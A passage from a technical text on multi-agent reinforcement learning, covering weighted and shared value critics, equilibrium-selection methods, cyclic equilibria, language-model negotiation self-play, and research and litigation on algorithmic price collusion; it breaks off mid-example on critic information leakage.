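In the museum game with the scuffle, flipping the sign of one side's value no longer gives the other's. A designer who still wants one critic for both sides has to choose another target, and the obvious candidate is a weighted sum of the rewards, $w\,r^1 + (1-w)\,r^2$. If both sides have the same discount factor, their values combine in the same proportions:

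$$V_w(s) = w\,V^1(s) + (1-w)\,V^2(s)$$

If the thief and the guard both learn to raise this number, they behave as if one planner controlled them both and gave the thief's interests a weight of $w$. With equal weights, the coins drop out of the planner's payoff, because the thief gains what the guard loses. Only the scuffle remains:

| | Guard watches A | Guard watches B |
|---|---|---|
| Thief enters A | −2 | 0 |
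| Thief enters B | 0 | −2 |

The guard learns to stay out of the thief's way, and the planner is indifferent to whether the thief takes three coins or one. Neither player has these preferences. With a weight of 3/4 for the thief, the planner prefers the three-coin theft, which it values at 1.5. With a weight of 1/4, it prefers the one-coin theft, which it values at −0.5, because it still values a scuffle at −2.

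In the original museum game, without the scuffle, the weighted sum simplifies to $(2w-1)V^1$. This is a scaled-down version of the thief's value if $w$ is above one half and of the guard's if $w$ is below. In the earlier example, a weight of three quarters on the thief's critic gave an average of 0.5, which is half the thief's value of 1. Training both players on this average would teach the guard to help the thief. If $w$ is one half, the critic learns a constant zero and gives neither player a learning signal.

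### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the best-known game with partly conflicting interests. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Let the first player cooperate with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$. The first player's expected payoff is

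$$u_1 = 3pq + 5(1-p)q + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 - p + 4q - pq$$

Its slope with respect to $p$ is $-1-q$, which becomes $-(1+p)$ when both players cooperate with the same probability $p$. This slope is negative for every $p$, so a player who follows the gradient of its own payoff always moves towards defection.

The sum of the two payoffs is $2 + 3p + 3q - 2pq$. Its slope with respect to $p$ is $3 - 2q$, or $3 - 2p$ when the probabilities are equal. The slope is always positive, so a player who follows the gradient of the sum moves towards cooperation.

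Suppose both players start at $p = 1/2$ and earn 2.25 each on average. A critic for the first player's own payoff values cooperation at 1.5 and defection at 3. A critic for the sum values cooperation at 5.5 and defection at 3.5. Even if the two critics have the same architecture, inputs and update rule, training with the first kind ends with a payoff of 1 for each player, and training with the second ends with 3. The summed target is better for the players but may be worse for other people. If the players were two shops and cooperating meant keeping prices high, their customers would pay more.

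A designer can also add only part of the other player's payoff, so that the first player maximizes $u_1 + \lambda u_2$ and the second maximizes $u_2 + \lambda u_1$. The slope at equal probabilities becomes $-(1+p) + \lambda(4-p)$. Defecting is always better if $\lambda$ is below 1/4, and cooperating is always better if it is above 2/3. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) uses this kind of threshold to measure the smallest share of their future rewards that all players must exchange to resolve the dilemma. With the payoffs used here, each player would have to pass on 40% and keep 60%, a ratio equal to the upper threshold of 2/3.

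One value estimate is enough for both players when $\lambda = 1$, because they have the same target, and when $\lambda = -1$, because their targets differ only in sign. For any value in between, the two targets are generally different functions and need separate estimates. This includes $\lambda = 0$, where each player cares only about its own payoff.

The effect of equal weights depends on the units of each player's payoffs. If the second player's payoffs were recorded in cents instead of dimes, they would all be ten times larger. This would not change the behavior of a player that maximizes its own payoff. But a planner that adds the two players' payoffs would now get 33 for mutual cooperation and 50 when the first player cooperates and the second defects, so it would train the first player to let itself be exploited. The choice of weights and units therefore determines whose interests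 count for more.

Even when the units are comparable, the highest total may come with a very unequal split. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum of the payoffs with proportional fairness, which is the sum of their logarithms. A split of 9 and 1 has a higher sum than a split of 4 and 4, but 4 and 4 has a higher sum of logarithms because 4 × 4 is more than 9 × 1. The players are then trained on an objective that favors equality, which again may not match what either of them wants.

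### Choosing among equilibria

If the players are meant to pursue their own interests, the designer could try to extend minimax-Q instead. Each player gets a table of values for every combination of actions, and the algorithm replaces the minimax value of each stage game with the value of an equilibrium. But the equilibria of a general-sum game can differ in value, as they do in the dilemma with $\lambda = 1/2$. Each cell gives the first player's payoff and then the second's:

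| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 4.5, 4.5 | 2.5, 5 |
| First defects | 5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Each player now wants to defect if the other cooperates and to cooperate if the other defects. In two of the game's equilibria, one player defects and gets 5 while the other cooperates and gets 2.5. In the third, each player cooperates with probability 2/3 and expects about 3.83. The game's "equilibrium value" is therefore undefined until someone chooses one of the three.

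Three extensions of Q-learning define a state's value differently. Nash-Q, described in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003), uses the value of some Nash equilibrium of the current stage game. *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) describes the other two. Friend-Q assumes that the other player will help and takes the highest value in the learner's own table, while Foe-Q assumes that the other player is an enemy and takes the minimax value.

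*Correlated-Q*, from Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005), in *Correlated Q-Learning*, uses a correlated equilibrium. Here a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and tells each player only its own part, and no player gains by disobeying. There are usually many such equilibria, so the algorithm needs a further rule. The utilitarian version maximizes the total payoff, the egalitarian version maximizes the lowest payoff, and the dictatorial version maximizes the payoff of one named player. The rules give different answers for the game above:

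| Rule | Value for first player | Value for second player | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-Q, one possible choice | 5 | 2.5 | First defects, second cooperates |
| Nash-Q, another choice | 3.83 | 3.83 | Each cooperates two times in three |
| Friend-Q | 5 | 5 | Both defect and get 1.5 |
| Foe-Q | 2.5 | 2.5 | Both cooperate and get 4.5 |
| Correlated-Q, utilitarian | 4.125 | 4.125 | Both cooperate half the time; otherwise one of them defects |
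| Correlated-Q, dictatorial | 5 | 2.5 | First defects, second cooperates |

With Friend-Q, each player expects the other to give way, so their two values add up to 10, although no outcome of the game is worth more than 9 in total. With Foe-Q, each player assumes the worst, and both end up better off than they expected. Nash-Q can also fail if the players choose different equilibria, and if each picks the one it prefers, both defect.

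Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: A Critical Survey*, consider this a basic flaw in the approach. If there are several equilibria, the players need an outside "oracle" to coordinate their choice, which raises the question of why they should learn to coordinate at all. Shoham et al. similarly argue that the algorithm for correlated equilibria assumes a mediator's signal that may not exist when the agents play.

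The convergence guarantees mostly cover games in which this problem does not arise. Nash-Q provably converges if every stage game during learning has either a joint action that is best for everybody or a saddle point, as in a zero-sum game. Shoham and colleagues object that a game is very unlikely to meet this condition at every intermediate step, and that it is hard to check in advance. Hu and Wellman's experiments on two small grid games suggest that the condition is stricter than necessary. Both games violated it, yet learning always converged in the game with one equilibrium Q-function, though it sometimes failed to converge in the game with three. Greenwald and colleagues prove that some versions of Correlated-Q converge in zero-sum games ($\lambda = -1$) and in games where everyone has the same interests ($\lambda = 1$), but one value estimate was already enough in both.

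If nobody chooses an equilibrium, the learning process determines where the players end up. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists this among the points where the parallel between games and reinforcement learning fails. Independent learners whose choices are somewhat noisy tend towards the equilibrium that is safer when the other player is unpredictable, even if another equilibrium gives every player a higher reward.

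### When action values are not enough

An equilibrium is stationary if each player's behaviour depends only on the current state. Even when a game has only one such equilibrium, which removes the selection problem, correct action values may be insufficient. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, proves this with a two-state game. Only the first player has a choice in state 1, and only the second player has a choice in state 2. The player whose turn it is can keep the turn or pass it to the other player, and the discount factor is 0.75.

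| State and move | First player's reward | Second player's reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, first player keeps | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| State 1, first player sends | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| State 2, second player keeps | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| State 2, second player sends | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the first player always sends, the second does better by sending too. But then the first player prefers to keep, so the second also prefers to keep, and the first prefers to send again. No pair of deterministic policies is therefore stable. In the only stationary equilibrium, the first player sends with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 5/12.

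At this equilibrium, keeping and sending are both worth 4 to the first player in state 1, so these values alone don't determine how often it should send. The first player should send two times in three because the second player would change its behaviour if the first player sent more or less often.

A small change to the rewards makes the difficulty concrete. Pay the second player 0.25 instead of 0 when the first player keeps, and also when the second player sends. In the new equilibrium, the first player sends only half the time. Yet every action value, for both players and in both states, is exactly the same as before:

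| State and move | Value to first player | Value to second player |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, first player keeps | 4 | 4 |
| State 1, first player sends | 4 | 6 |
| State 2, second player keeps | 7 | 4 |
| State 2, second player sends | 3 | 4 |

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every game of this type has a counterpart with the same action values but a different equilibrium. An algorithm that works out the policy from these values alone therefore cannot be right in both games.

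Zinkevich and colleagues mention that keeping the state values as well might solve the problem, and in this example it does. In the original game, state 1 is worth 16/3 to the second player, which is two thirds of the way from 4 to 6, so the first player must be sending with probability 2/3. In the modified game, the state is worth 5, halfway between them. The first player's policy can therefore be recovered from the second player's values, which a learner with only its own critic would not have. At the time, Zinkevich and colleagues knew of no algorithm that used both kinds of value in this way.

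The theorem applies to methods that derive the policy from action values. An actor-critic method stores the policy separately, so it could in principle represent the right probabilities. But once both actions are worth 4, every probability has the same expected value for the first player, so the critic's values don't favor 2/3.

Zinkevich and colleagues also studied an algorithm that repeatedly updates the values and picks the best action in each state. In this game, the values never settle and the players' actions cycle. Starting from values of zero, both players first keep. The first player then switches to sending, the second follows, the first goes back to keeping, and so does the second.

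One proposal is to treat the cycle as the solution. In a *cyclic equilibrium*, the players go through a fixed sequence of policies, and nobody gains by deviating at any point. The sequence consists of the algorithm's repeating policies in reverse order, because the algorithm works backwards from the future. The players also need a common clock to know which policy to play.

In tests on thousands of random games with alternating turns, the algorithm settled into a cycle of at most 100 policies 99.99% of the time. In games with simultaneous moves, the utilitarian version of the method found a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time. In 26% of the largest games, none of the methods reached a stationary equilibrium.

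Part of the difficulty is computational. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) proves that finding even an approximate stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard in two-player turn-based games. PPAD is a class of problems that includes finding Nash equilibria, and there is no known fast general algorithm for its hardest problems. The same paper gives an algorithm that learns approximate equilibria if the policies may change over time. Its hardness result also covers a weaker kind of stationary equilibrium, in which players commit in advance to following a mediator. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) proves that this weaker kind is still hard to find when only one of the two players can affect the next state.

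Littman left general-sum games out of his minimax-Q paper, expecting to deal with them soon afterwards. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, he writes that it is "not really clear that the general sum setting can be meaningfully solved."

### Players who share weights

So far each player has had its own policy. With parameter sharing, one network acts for all of them, and it may seem that this must also merge their interests. Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*, show that it does not. In their setting, each agent receives its own reward, and the network's input includes the agent's type. Let $V_i(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be agent $i$'s expected return if it uses policy $\pi_1$ while everyone else uses $\pi_2$, and average this over the $n$ agents:

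$$\hat V(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i(\pi_1, \pi_2)$$

The usual update for a shared policy provably follows the gradient of $\hat V$ with respect to its first argument only. In effect, the update picks an agent at random, changes that agent's policy to improve its own return while the others' policies stay fixed, and then gives every agent the new policy.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if one network plays both sides and cooperates with probability $p$, each player earns $1 + 3p - p^2$ on average. The slope is $3 - 2p$, which is positive, so the network would earn more by cooperating more. But the update treats the other player's $p$ as fixed, which makes the slope $-(1+p)$, so the shared policy learns to defect, just as two separate policies would. It would learn to cooperate if the designer rewarded each player with the sum of both players' rewards.

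A *shared equilibrium* is a policy $\pi^*$ that is a best response to itself in this averaged game. If all the other agents play $\pi^*$, a randomly chosen agent can't raise its expected return by switching to another policy. Vadori and colleagues compare the game to one in which two people each submit a chess program before a coin toss decides who plays White, so a good program must be able to play both colours.

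If the network receives its role as an input and is flexible enough to treat the roles separately, it can maximize the average only by playing a best response in each role. In the museum, a shared equilibrium is then also an ordinary equilibrium. This can fail without that input. Suppose a single policy chooses room A or B with no input showing whether it is the thief or the guard, and it currently always chooses A. A copy that switched to B would gain one coin as the thief but lose three as the guard, an average change of −1 coin. Always choosing A is therefore a shared equilibrium, but it isn't an ordinary one, because the thief alone would gain by switching.

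Sharing weights can also determine which equilibrium the players reach. In the dilemma with $\lambda = 1/2$, separate policies that start slightly different diverge until one always cooperates and the other always defects. A single policy without role labels gives both players the same strategy, so it cannot diverge like this and settles at cooperating with probability 2/3.

Vadori and colleagues prove that this kind of training reaches an approximate shared equilibrium in a finite number of steps, but the proof assumes a condition they call extended transitivity. It requires a bounded measure of "skill" that rises by at least a minimum amount whenever a new policy scores clearly higher against the old policy than the old policy does against itself. This rules out games like rock-paper-scissors, where successive improvements lead back to the first policy. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets the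 condition, with the tendency to defect as the skill.

### Negotiating language models

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) tested a language model on Deal or No Deal, a negotiation game in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items. The players exchange messages and then submit secret proposals, and both score zero unless the proposals are compatible. If the players' item scores are $X$ and $Y$, the first player's reward is $X + \lambda Y$. The paper tested $\lambda$ at 1 (cooperative), 0 (semi-competitive) and −1 (strictly competitive).

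In each round, GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself. The program then fine-tuned the model on the dialogues of players who scored above the average reward over both players. This average serves as a common baseline. It is always zero in the strictly competitive game, but comparing each player's own reward with it still separates winners from losers.

| | Self-play, before and after | With people, before and after |
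|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive ($\lambda = 0$) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Cooperative ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |

The "after" scores are the best from up to ten rounds. The cooperative reward counts both players' points, so a score of 12.1 is about 6 points per player, hardly more than the 5.8 in the semi-competitive game. Selfish players in this game also need to reach an agreement, which may be why the choice of target made so little difference.

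Most of the improvement came from learning to reach agreements at all. The untrained model reached one in only 6.8% of its games against itself, compared with 96.4% after semi-competitive training and 91.0% after cooperative training. The trained models were not especially good negotiators. Only 49% of semi-competitive games and 38% of cooperative games with people ended in an outcome that could not have been improved for one player without hurting the other.

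Training failed in the strictly competitive version, although self-play has its best theoretical guarantees in this kind of game. The model learned to propose what its opponent should receive instead of what it wanted for itself. Two copies that both do this still submit matching proposals, so agreements in self-play became more frequent. The model did not improve against GPT-4, and in preliminary tests about 95% of its games with people ended without agreement. A player who is about to lose does better by refusing, so the reversed proposals are clearer evidence of failure than the low agreement rate. Liao and colleagues attribute the failure to having too few successful games to learn from, so the result is weak evidence about zero-sum training in general.

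Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) test the target's effect more directly in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. In their game, two players exchange messages and then each claim some of ten coins. In every round, the coins are worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other. If both claim everything, they get five coins each, for an average reward of 27.5. If the player who values the coins less leaves them all to the other, the average is 50.

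Piche and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with the same algorithm on two different rewards. Models trained on their own rewards learned to claim everything and averaged 27.5 when they played each other. Models trained on the sum of both players' rewards averaged 49.9. But when the two types played each other, the models trained on the sum scored 17.5 and the others scored 50.6. Training on the sum gives a player no incentive to protect its own share, because moving reward from one player to the other leaves the sum unchanged.

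They also tested a method called Advantage Alignment, which keeps the players' estimates separate and combines them in a way that depends on what has happened so far. In place of its own advantage $A^1_t$ at time $t$, the first player learns from

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term. If the first player has recently done better than expected, the sum in brackets is positive, and the update favours actions that also help the second player. If it has done worse, the sum is negative and the update favours actions that hurt the second player. This is a weighted sum of interests whose weight can change sign, and it teaches the model to return favours and punish greed.

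Models trained this way averaged 41.6 with each other. Against the selfish models they earned 26.2 to their opponents' 30.0, losing by much less than the unconditional cooperators did. When Piche and colleagues trained a new model to exploit one of them, the new model learned to cooperate. However, two of the eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and the method requires both players' advantages during training.

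## Does sharing a value estimate make competitors collude?

Rival shops are in much the same position as the players in the last section. They compete for customers, but they all earn more when prices are high, and the customers pay the difference. As more firms let software set their prices, competition authorities worry that prices could stay high without any agreement between the firms.

Competitors could come to collude in at least three ways. A designer could train several firms' pricing policies on one critic that predicts their joint profit. Firms with separate critics could each learn that undercutting a rival is unprofitable. Rivals could also buy their value estimates, or the prices themselves, from the same supplier. Only the joint-profit critic raises prices by design, and firms with separate critics can reach high prices without sharing anything.

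### A market with two firms

In an example from *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (Harrington, 2022), two firms sell similar products that cost 10 each to make. If they charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, the first firm sells $100 - p_1 + 0.6\,p_2$ units, so it loses customers when it raises its own price and gains some when its rival does. The second firm's sales follow the same formula with the prices swapped.

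The first firm's profit is

$$(p_1 - 10)(100 - p_1 + 0.6\,p_2)$$

and its slope with respect to the firm's own price is $110 - 2p_1 + 0.6\,p_2$. When both firms charge the same price $p$, the slope is $110 - 1.4p$, which is zero at $p = 78.57$. This competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single round.

A critic for joint profit also includes what the second firm earns from customers who leave the first. This adds $0.6(p_2 - 10)$ to the slope. At equal prices, the total slope is $104 - 0.8p$, which is zero only at $p = 130$.

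| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 78.57 | 4,702 | 4,702 |
| Both charge 130 | 5,760 | 5,760 |
| First charges 94, second charges 130 | 7,056 | 3,168 |

The last row shows the first firm's best reply to a price of 130. Undercutting plays the role of defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Suppose both firms start at a price of 100. The slope is −30 if a firm's critic predicts its own profit, so the firm lowers its price, and +24 if the critic predicts joint profit, so the firm raises it. The slope would still be −30 if the own-profit critic also took the rival's price as an input.

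### Separate learners that keep prices high

That calculation treats each round as if it were the only one. Firms that meet repeatedly and remember past prices can keep prices high by punishing undercutting. Suppose both charge 130 but switch to 78.57 for two rounds after either undercuts the other. Undercutting brings a firm an extra 1,296 immediately but costs it 1,058 in each of the next two rounds. With a discount factor of 0.95, those losses are worth about 1,960, so undercutting doesn't pay. Economists call keeping prices high in this way tacit collusion if the firms never communicate.

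Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether simple algorithms can learn to collude by themselves in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They simulated two firms that each ran Q-learning with its own table of values. The state was the pair of prices from the previous round, so 15 possible prices gave 225 states and 3,375 entries per table. Each firm learned only from its own profit, with a discount factor of 0.95. The firms did not know the demand formula, exchanged no messages and shared no estimates.

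At first they chose prices at random, and they experimented less and less over time. A session ended when neither firm's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and measured the result by the profit gain

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm, $\pi^N$ the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ the profit at the joint-profit price. In the example above, a profit of 5,231 per firm would be a gain of 50%.

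The average gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination of learning rate and amount of experimentation, and 85% for the combination studied most closely.

High prices could also mean that the algorithms had learned badly. To rule this out, Calvano and colleagues took away the conditions that make punishment work. Firms with no memory of past prices earned only slightly more than competitive profits. Firms that cared little about the future (a discount factor of 0.35) had a profit gain of 16%, of which up to 12 percentage points could come from rounding to the available prices.

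They also forced one trained firm to cut its price for a single round. When both had been charging 1.78, the other firm cut its own price in response by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, which was still above the competitive price of about 1.47. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the first firm's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. This is good evidence that the firms kept prices high by punishing price cuts.

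The gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. It was still 76% when one of two firms had half the other's costs. Competitors therefore do not need a shared critic to collude. The firms did share one input, last round's prices, but in many online markets anyone can look up prices.

### Would a sensible firm use such an algorithm?

With settings in the middle of the tested range, learning took 850,000 rounds on average. That would be about 24 years for a shop that changed its prices every 15 minutes. But Calvano and colleagues argue that profits start to rise much earlier, and that firms could train their software in simulation first.

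Simulation helps only partly, because the firms learn to coordinate with a particular partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners, the gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. It recovered, though not quite fully, in less than a tenth of the original training time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) discusses a further objection by den Boer and colleagues that a rational firm might choose a different algorithm if a rival can exploit Q-learning while it is still learning.

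Both firms in the original experiment also used the same algorithm with the same settings, which may be a form of coordination. In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) treat the choice of settings as a game between the designers. They show that gradually reducing experimentation, as in Calvano and colleagues' design, is not a best response. In the game's equilibrium, prices are noisy and only slightly above the competitive level.

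Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) examine both problems together in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, presented at the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learners and sorted the resulting 1,000 policies by how well they cooperated with their training partner and how well they held up against an opponent trained to exploit them. In a "meta-game", each firm chooses a type of policy and a learning rate. The program draws a policy of the chosen type, pairs it with an opponent it hasn't trained with, and runs the two against each other for 10,000 rounds, or about three months at one price change every 15 minutes.

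The firms still colluded when both had costs of 1. In one equilibrium of the meta-game, both chose collusive but exploitable policies with a high learning rate that let them adapt quickly, and their profit gain was about 70%. In another, they mixed these with more robust policies, and their profit gain was about 50%.

However, the result depended on the firms' costs. When both had costs of 0.8, the only pure-strategy equilibrium had both firms choosing policies that barely collude, but in a mixed equilibrium they chose colluding policies more than three quarters of the time. When one firm had costs of 1 and the other 0.8, collusion did not last, because the lower-cost firm had more to gain from undercutting and always chose policies that barely collude. This contrasts with the 76% in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, where the gap in costs was larger but neither firm could choose its settings.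 The firms in the meta-game knew each other's costs, which real competitors often don't.

Luo and colleagues also tested a small language model, GPT-5 mini, with a choice of four prices. They gave it records of earlier games and sometimes a strategic hint. Two combinations were equilibria, and both produced profits close to full collusion after the model had seen a game against a partner that rewards cooperation. Without any record, it mostly charged the competitive price. The test covered only six strategies in games of 50 rounds, so it is weaker evidence than the Q-learning results.

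They also found that Q-learners that had trained together reached gains above 80% with little or no further learning, while those that had not trained together had to adapt to each other first. A common training run can therefore give rivals a head start even if their value tables are separate.

Neither Calvano and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues compared separate critics with a centralized one, so their results don't show how much a shared critic would add to collusion. A direct test would keep the market and the learning rule fixed and compare a critic given one firm's information, a critic given both firms' information, and a critic that predicts joint profit. In the two-firm example, the joint-profit critic would push prices towards 130. The effect of giving the critic both firms' information is harder to predict. The extra information reduces the noise from the rival's experiments,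 which might help firms find the competitive price sooner or learn to punish undercutting. Advantage Alignment, the method in the last section that uses both players' advantages, gives some reason for concern, because returning favours and punishing greed would be tacit collusion between two shops.

### Buying prices from the same supplier

Many firms buy their pricing software from a specialist supplier, which may also serve their rivals. The supplier can pool data from all its customers, so rivals share inputs. They might also share an objective, if the supplier designs the software to maximize their joint profit. Harrington (2022) models whether a supplier would do this.

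In the model, demand varies because the 100 in the formula above is replaced by a number $a$ that changes from round to round. Only the supplier's software can track $a$. The supplier first announces a pricing rule and a fixed fee. Each firm then decides whether to subscribe, the software observes $a$, and both firms set their prices. A subscriber charges the price set by the rule. A firm that doesn't subscribe charges the same price at all times, chosen as the best reply to the rule.

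The supplier wants to earn as much as possible from fees. When demand varies enough, it sells to both firms. The most a firm will pay is then the difference between its profit when both subscribe and its profit if it stays out while its rival subscribes. For $a$ spread evenly between 80 and 120, three possible rules compare as follows:

| Pricing rule | Average price | Range of prices | Profit if both subscribe | Profit of a firm that stays out | Highest possible fee |
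|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive, $(a+10)/1.4$ | 78.57 | 64–93 | 4,770 | 4,702 | 68 |
| Supplier's best, $1.25a - 46.43$ | 78.57 | 54–104 | 4,785 | 4,702 | 83 |
| Joint profit, $1.25a + 5$ | 130 | 105–155 | 5,843 | 7,056 | none |

The joint-profit rule would be best for the two firms together, but neither would pay for it, because a firm that stayed out could undercut its rival and earn 7,056. The supplier therefore keeps the average price at the competitive level and makes prices respond more strongly to demand. This raises subscribers' profits without increasing what a non-subscriber could gain by exploiting them.

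Customers are still worse off. They buy the same quantity on average at the same average price, but the variance of prices is about three times what it would be if each firm had developed its own software. When demand hardly varies, the supplier does better by selling to only one firm. The supplier's rule then commits that firm to a higher average price, and the rival raises its price too.

Harrington's result depends on assuming that the supplier charges a fixed fee and that its pricing rule cannot depend on whether a firm's rival subscribes. If the supplier instead took a share of the firms' profits, it would have a reason to recommend the price that maximizes their joint profit. If the rule could depend on the rival's choice, the software could charge 130 when both firms subscribed and compete hard otherwise, which would remove the reward for not subscribing.

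*The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025) drops the assumption that subscribers must follow the rule. In its model, the supplier can threaten to cut off a firm that ignores its recommendations. The supplier could use this threat to enforce higher average prices, but it earns more by again keeping the average unchanged and making prices more sensitive to demand. The paper discloses that a defendant in litigation over such software had previously retained Harrington.

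The conclusion changes if the supplier maximizes its subscribers' joint profit while making sure that they continue to subscribe. In models of this case reviewed by Harrington (2026) in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, average prices rise above the competitive level, and they rise further when demand varies more. Subscribers accept a larger markup and don't undercut it because leaving would also mean losing the software's knowledge of demand.

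Pooled data can affect prices even when each firm pursues its own profit. *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing* (Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal) finds that software which takes rivals' demand into account makes prices more sensitive to demand and more closely correlated across sellers. Correlated prices therefore don't prove that the software is maximizing joint profit.

### Evidence from apartment rents

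Harrington (2026) derives a test from these models. If the subscribers have an agreement, their prices should rise as more competitors join; otherwise, their average price should stay the same.

The best-studied market is rental housing in the United States, where the software company RealPage recommends rents to many large landlords. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) collects data on which apartment managers used pricing software between 2005 and 2019 and combines it with data on rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas. By the end of 2019, about a quarter of the buildings in the data used the software.

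Some of the findings look like ordinary good pricing. During the recession of 2008–2010, buildings with the software lowered their rents and filled more apartments than similar buildings without it, so the software did not merely keep rents high. In the recovery, buildings with the software charged more and had more vacancies than the others.

But rents were also higher, and occupancy lower, where more of the neighbouring buildings used the same software. The share of neighbours using different software had no significant effect. This fits Harrington's test for an agreement, although buildings in the same neighbourhood might have faced the same rise in costs.

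To separate these explanations, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters in ten cities choose between apartments. They then tested whether rents were better explained by assuming that each landlord maximized its own profit or that all users of the same software maximized their joint profit. Before RealPage bought its rival in December 2017, the joint-profit assumption explained rents better for each of the two leading programs. They found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different programs, or across the combined group after the purchase, when the two programs were still separate.

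Calder-Wang and Kim put the effect at $25 a month per apartment across 4.2 million apartments, though their presentation slides give $53. *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), from the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates $70 a month, or 4% of rent, but it assumes rather than tests that the software coordinates rents. An article from the publisher PYMNTS, based on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, argues that landlords gain less from coordination because they have a fixed number of apartments, which would make a small estimate plausible.

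The evidence that users of the same software coordinate to some degree is fairly strong, but the degree is uncertain, and none of the researchers in these studies saw the algorithm. Calder-Wang and Kim say they cannot explain how the coordination came about or judge whether it was legal. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues are developing a method to distinguish the effect of better information from that of collusion (*Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, 2026).

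Calder-Wang and Kim also cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. It found that prices rose after stations adopted pricing algorithms in areas with two competitors, but not where a station had no competitor.

### What the law covers

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to fix prices. Renters who sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords from 2022 onwards alleged that the landlords had made such an agreement through RealPage. Harrington explains in a 2026 article that this is hard to prove because the subscribers may never talk to each other, and discussing prices with each of them is the supplier's normal job. Courts have let the apartment cases proceed but have dismissed some similar cases about hotels.

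Most of the large claims have ended in settlements, which leave open whether the software coordinated rents. The Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024 and settled in November 2025. Its complaint also alleged that pooling data was an unlawful exchange of information, so shared inputs may be a legal problem even without a shared target. In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

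Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia may still seek fines and court orders, but not compensation for residents, because the private settlements cover them. The District also has a case in its own court, but the judge has cancelled the March 2027 jury trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

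Several US cities have restricted such software for housing, and the Senate has considered a bill that would limit how pricing companies use data. Rules like these apply to shared suppliers, so they would not cover separate algorithms that learn to punish price cuts. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment with such algorithms, there was no supplier, no pooled data and no agreement to prove. For that case, Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts could order firms to hand over their algorithms for testing in a simulation of the market.

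## Does a critic that sees both sides leak private information?

In its complaint against RealPage, the federal government objected to the pooling of data as well as to coordinated rents. A centralized critic also pools data during training. For example, the critics for two poker programs may receive both hands, and one shop's critic may receive the other shop's costs. Developers discard the critic before the policies play, but its estimates have already shaped the policies, which might therefore retain some of the private information.

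A policy *leaks* if it acts on information that it does not receive during play. For example, a poker player's policy leaks if the player bets more exactly when the opponent's face-down cards are weak, with no visible evidence that they are. Betting more after watching the opponent fold all evening is not a leak, because the player could see the folds.

### A hidden coin

Suppose an opponent tosses a fair coin, looks at it and covers it with a cup. The guesser says heads or tails, winning 1 from the opponent if right and losing 1 to the opponent if wrong. The guesser's policy has the same form as the museum thief's, with a single parameter $\theta$ that starts at 0. The last factor in the policy update is therefore +0.5 for a guess of heads and −0.5 for a guess of tails.

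A critic that sees the coin can tell whether a guess will win. A local critic, which sees only what the guesser sees, values every guess at 0. If the critic's value takes the place of the return, the updates (leaving out the step size) are:

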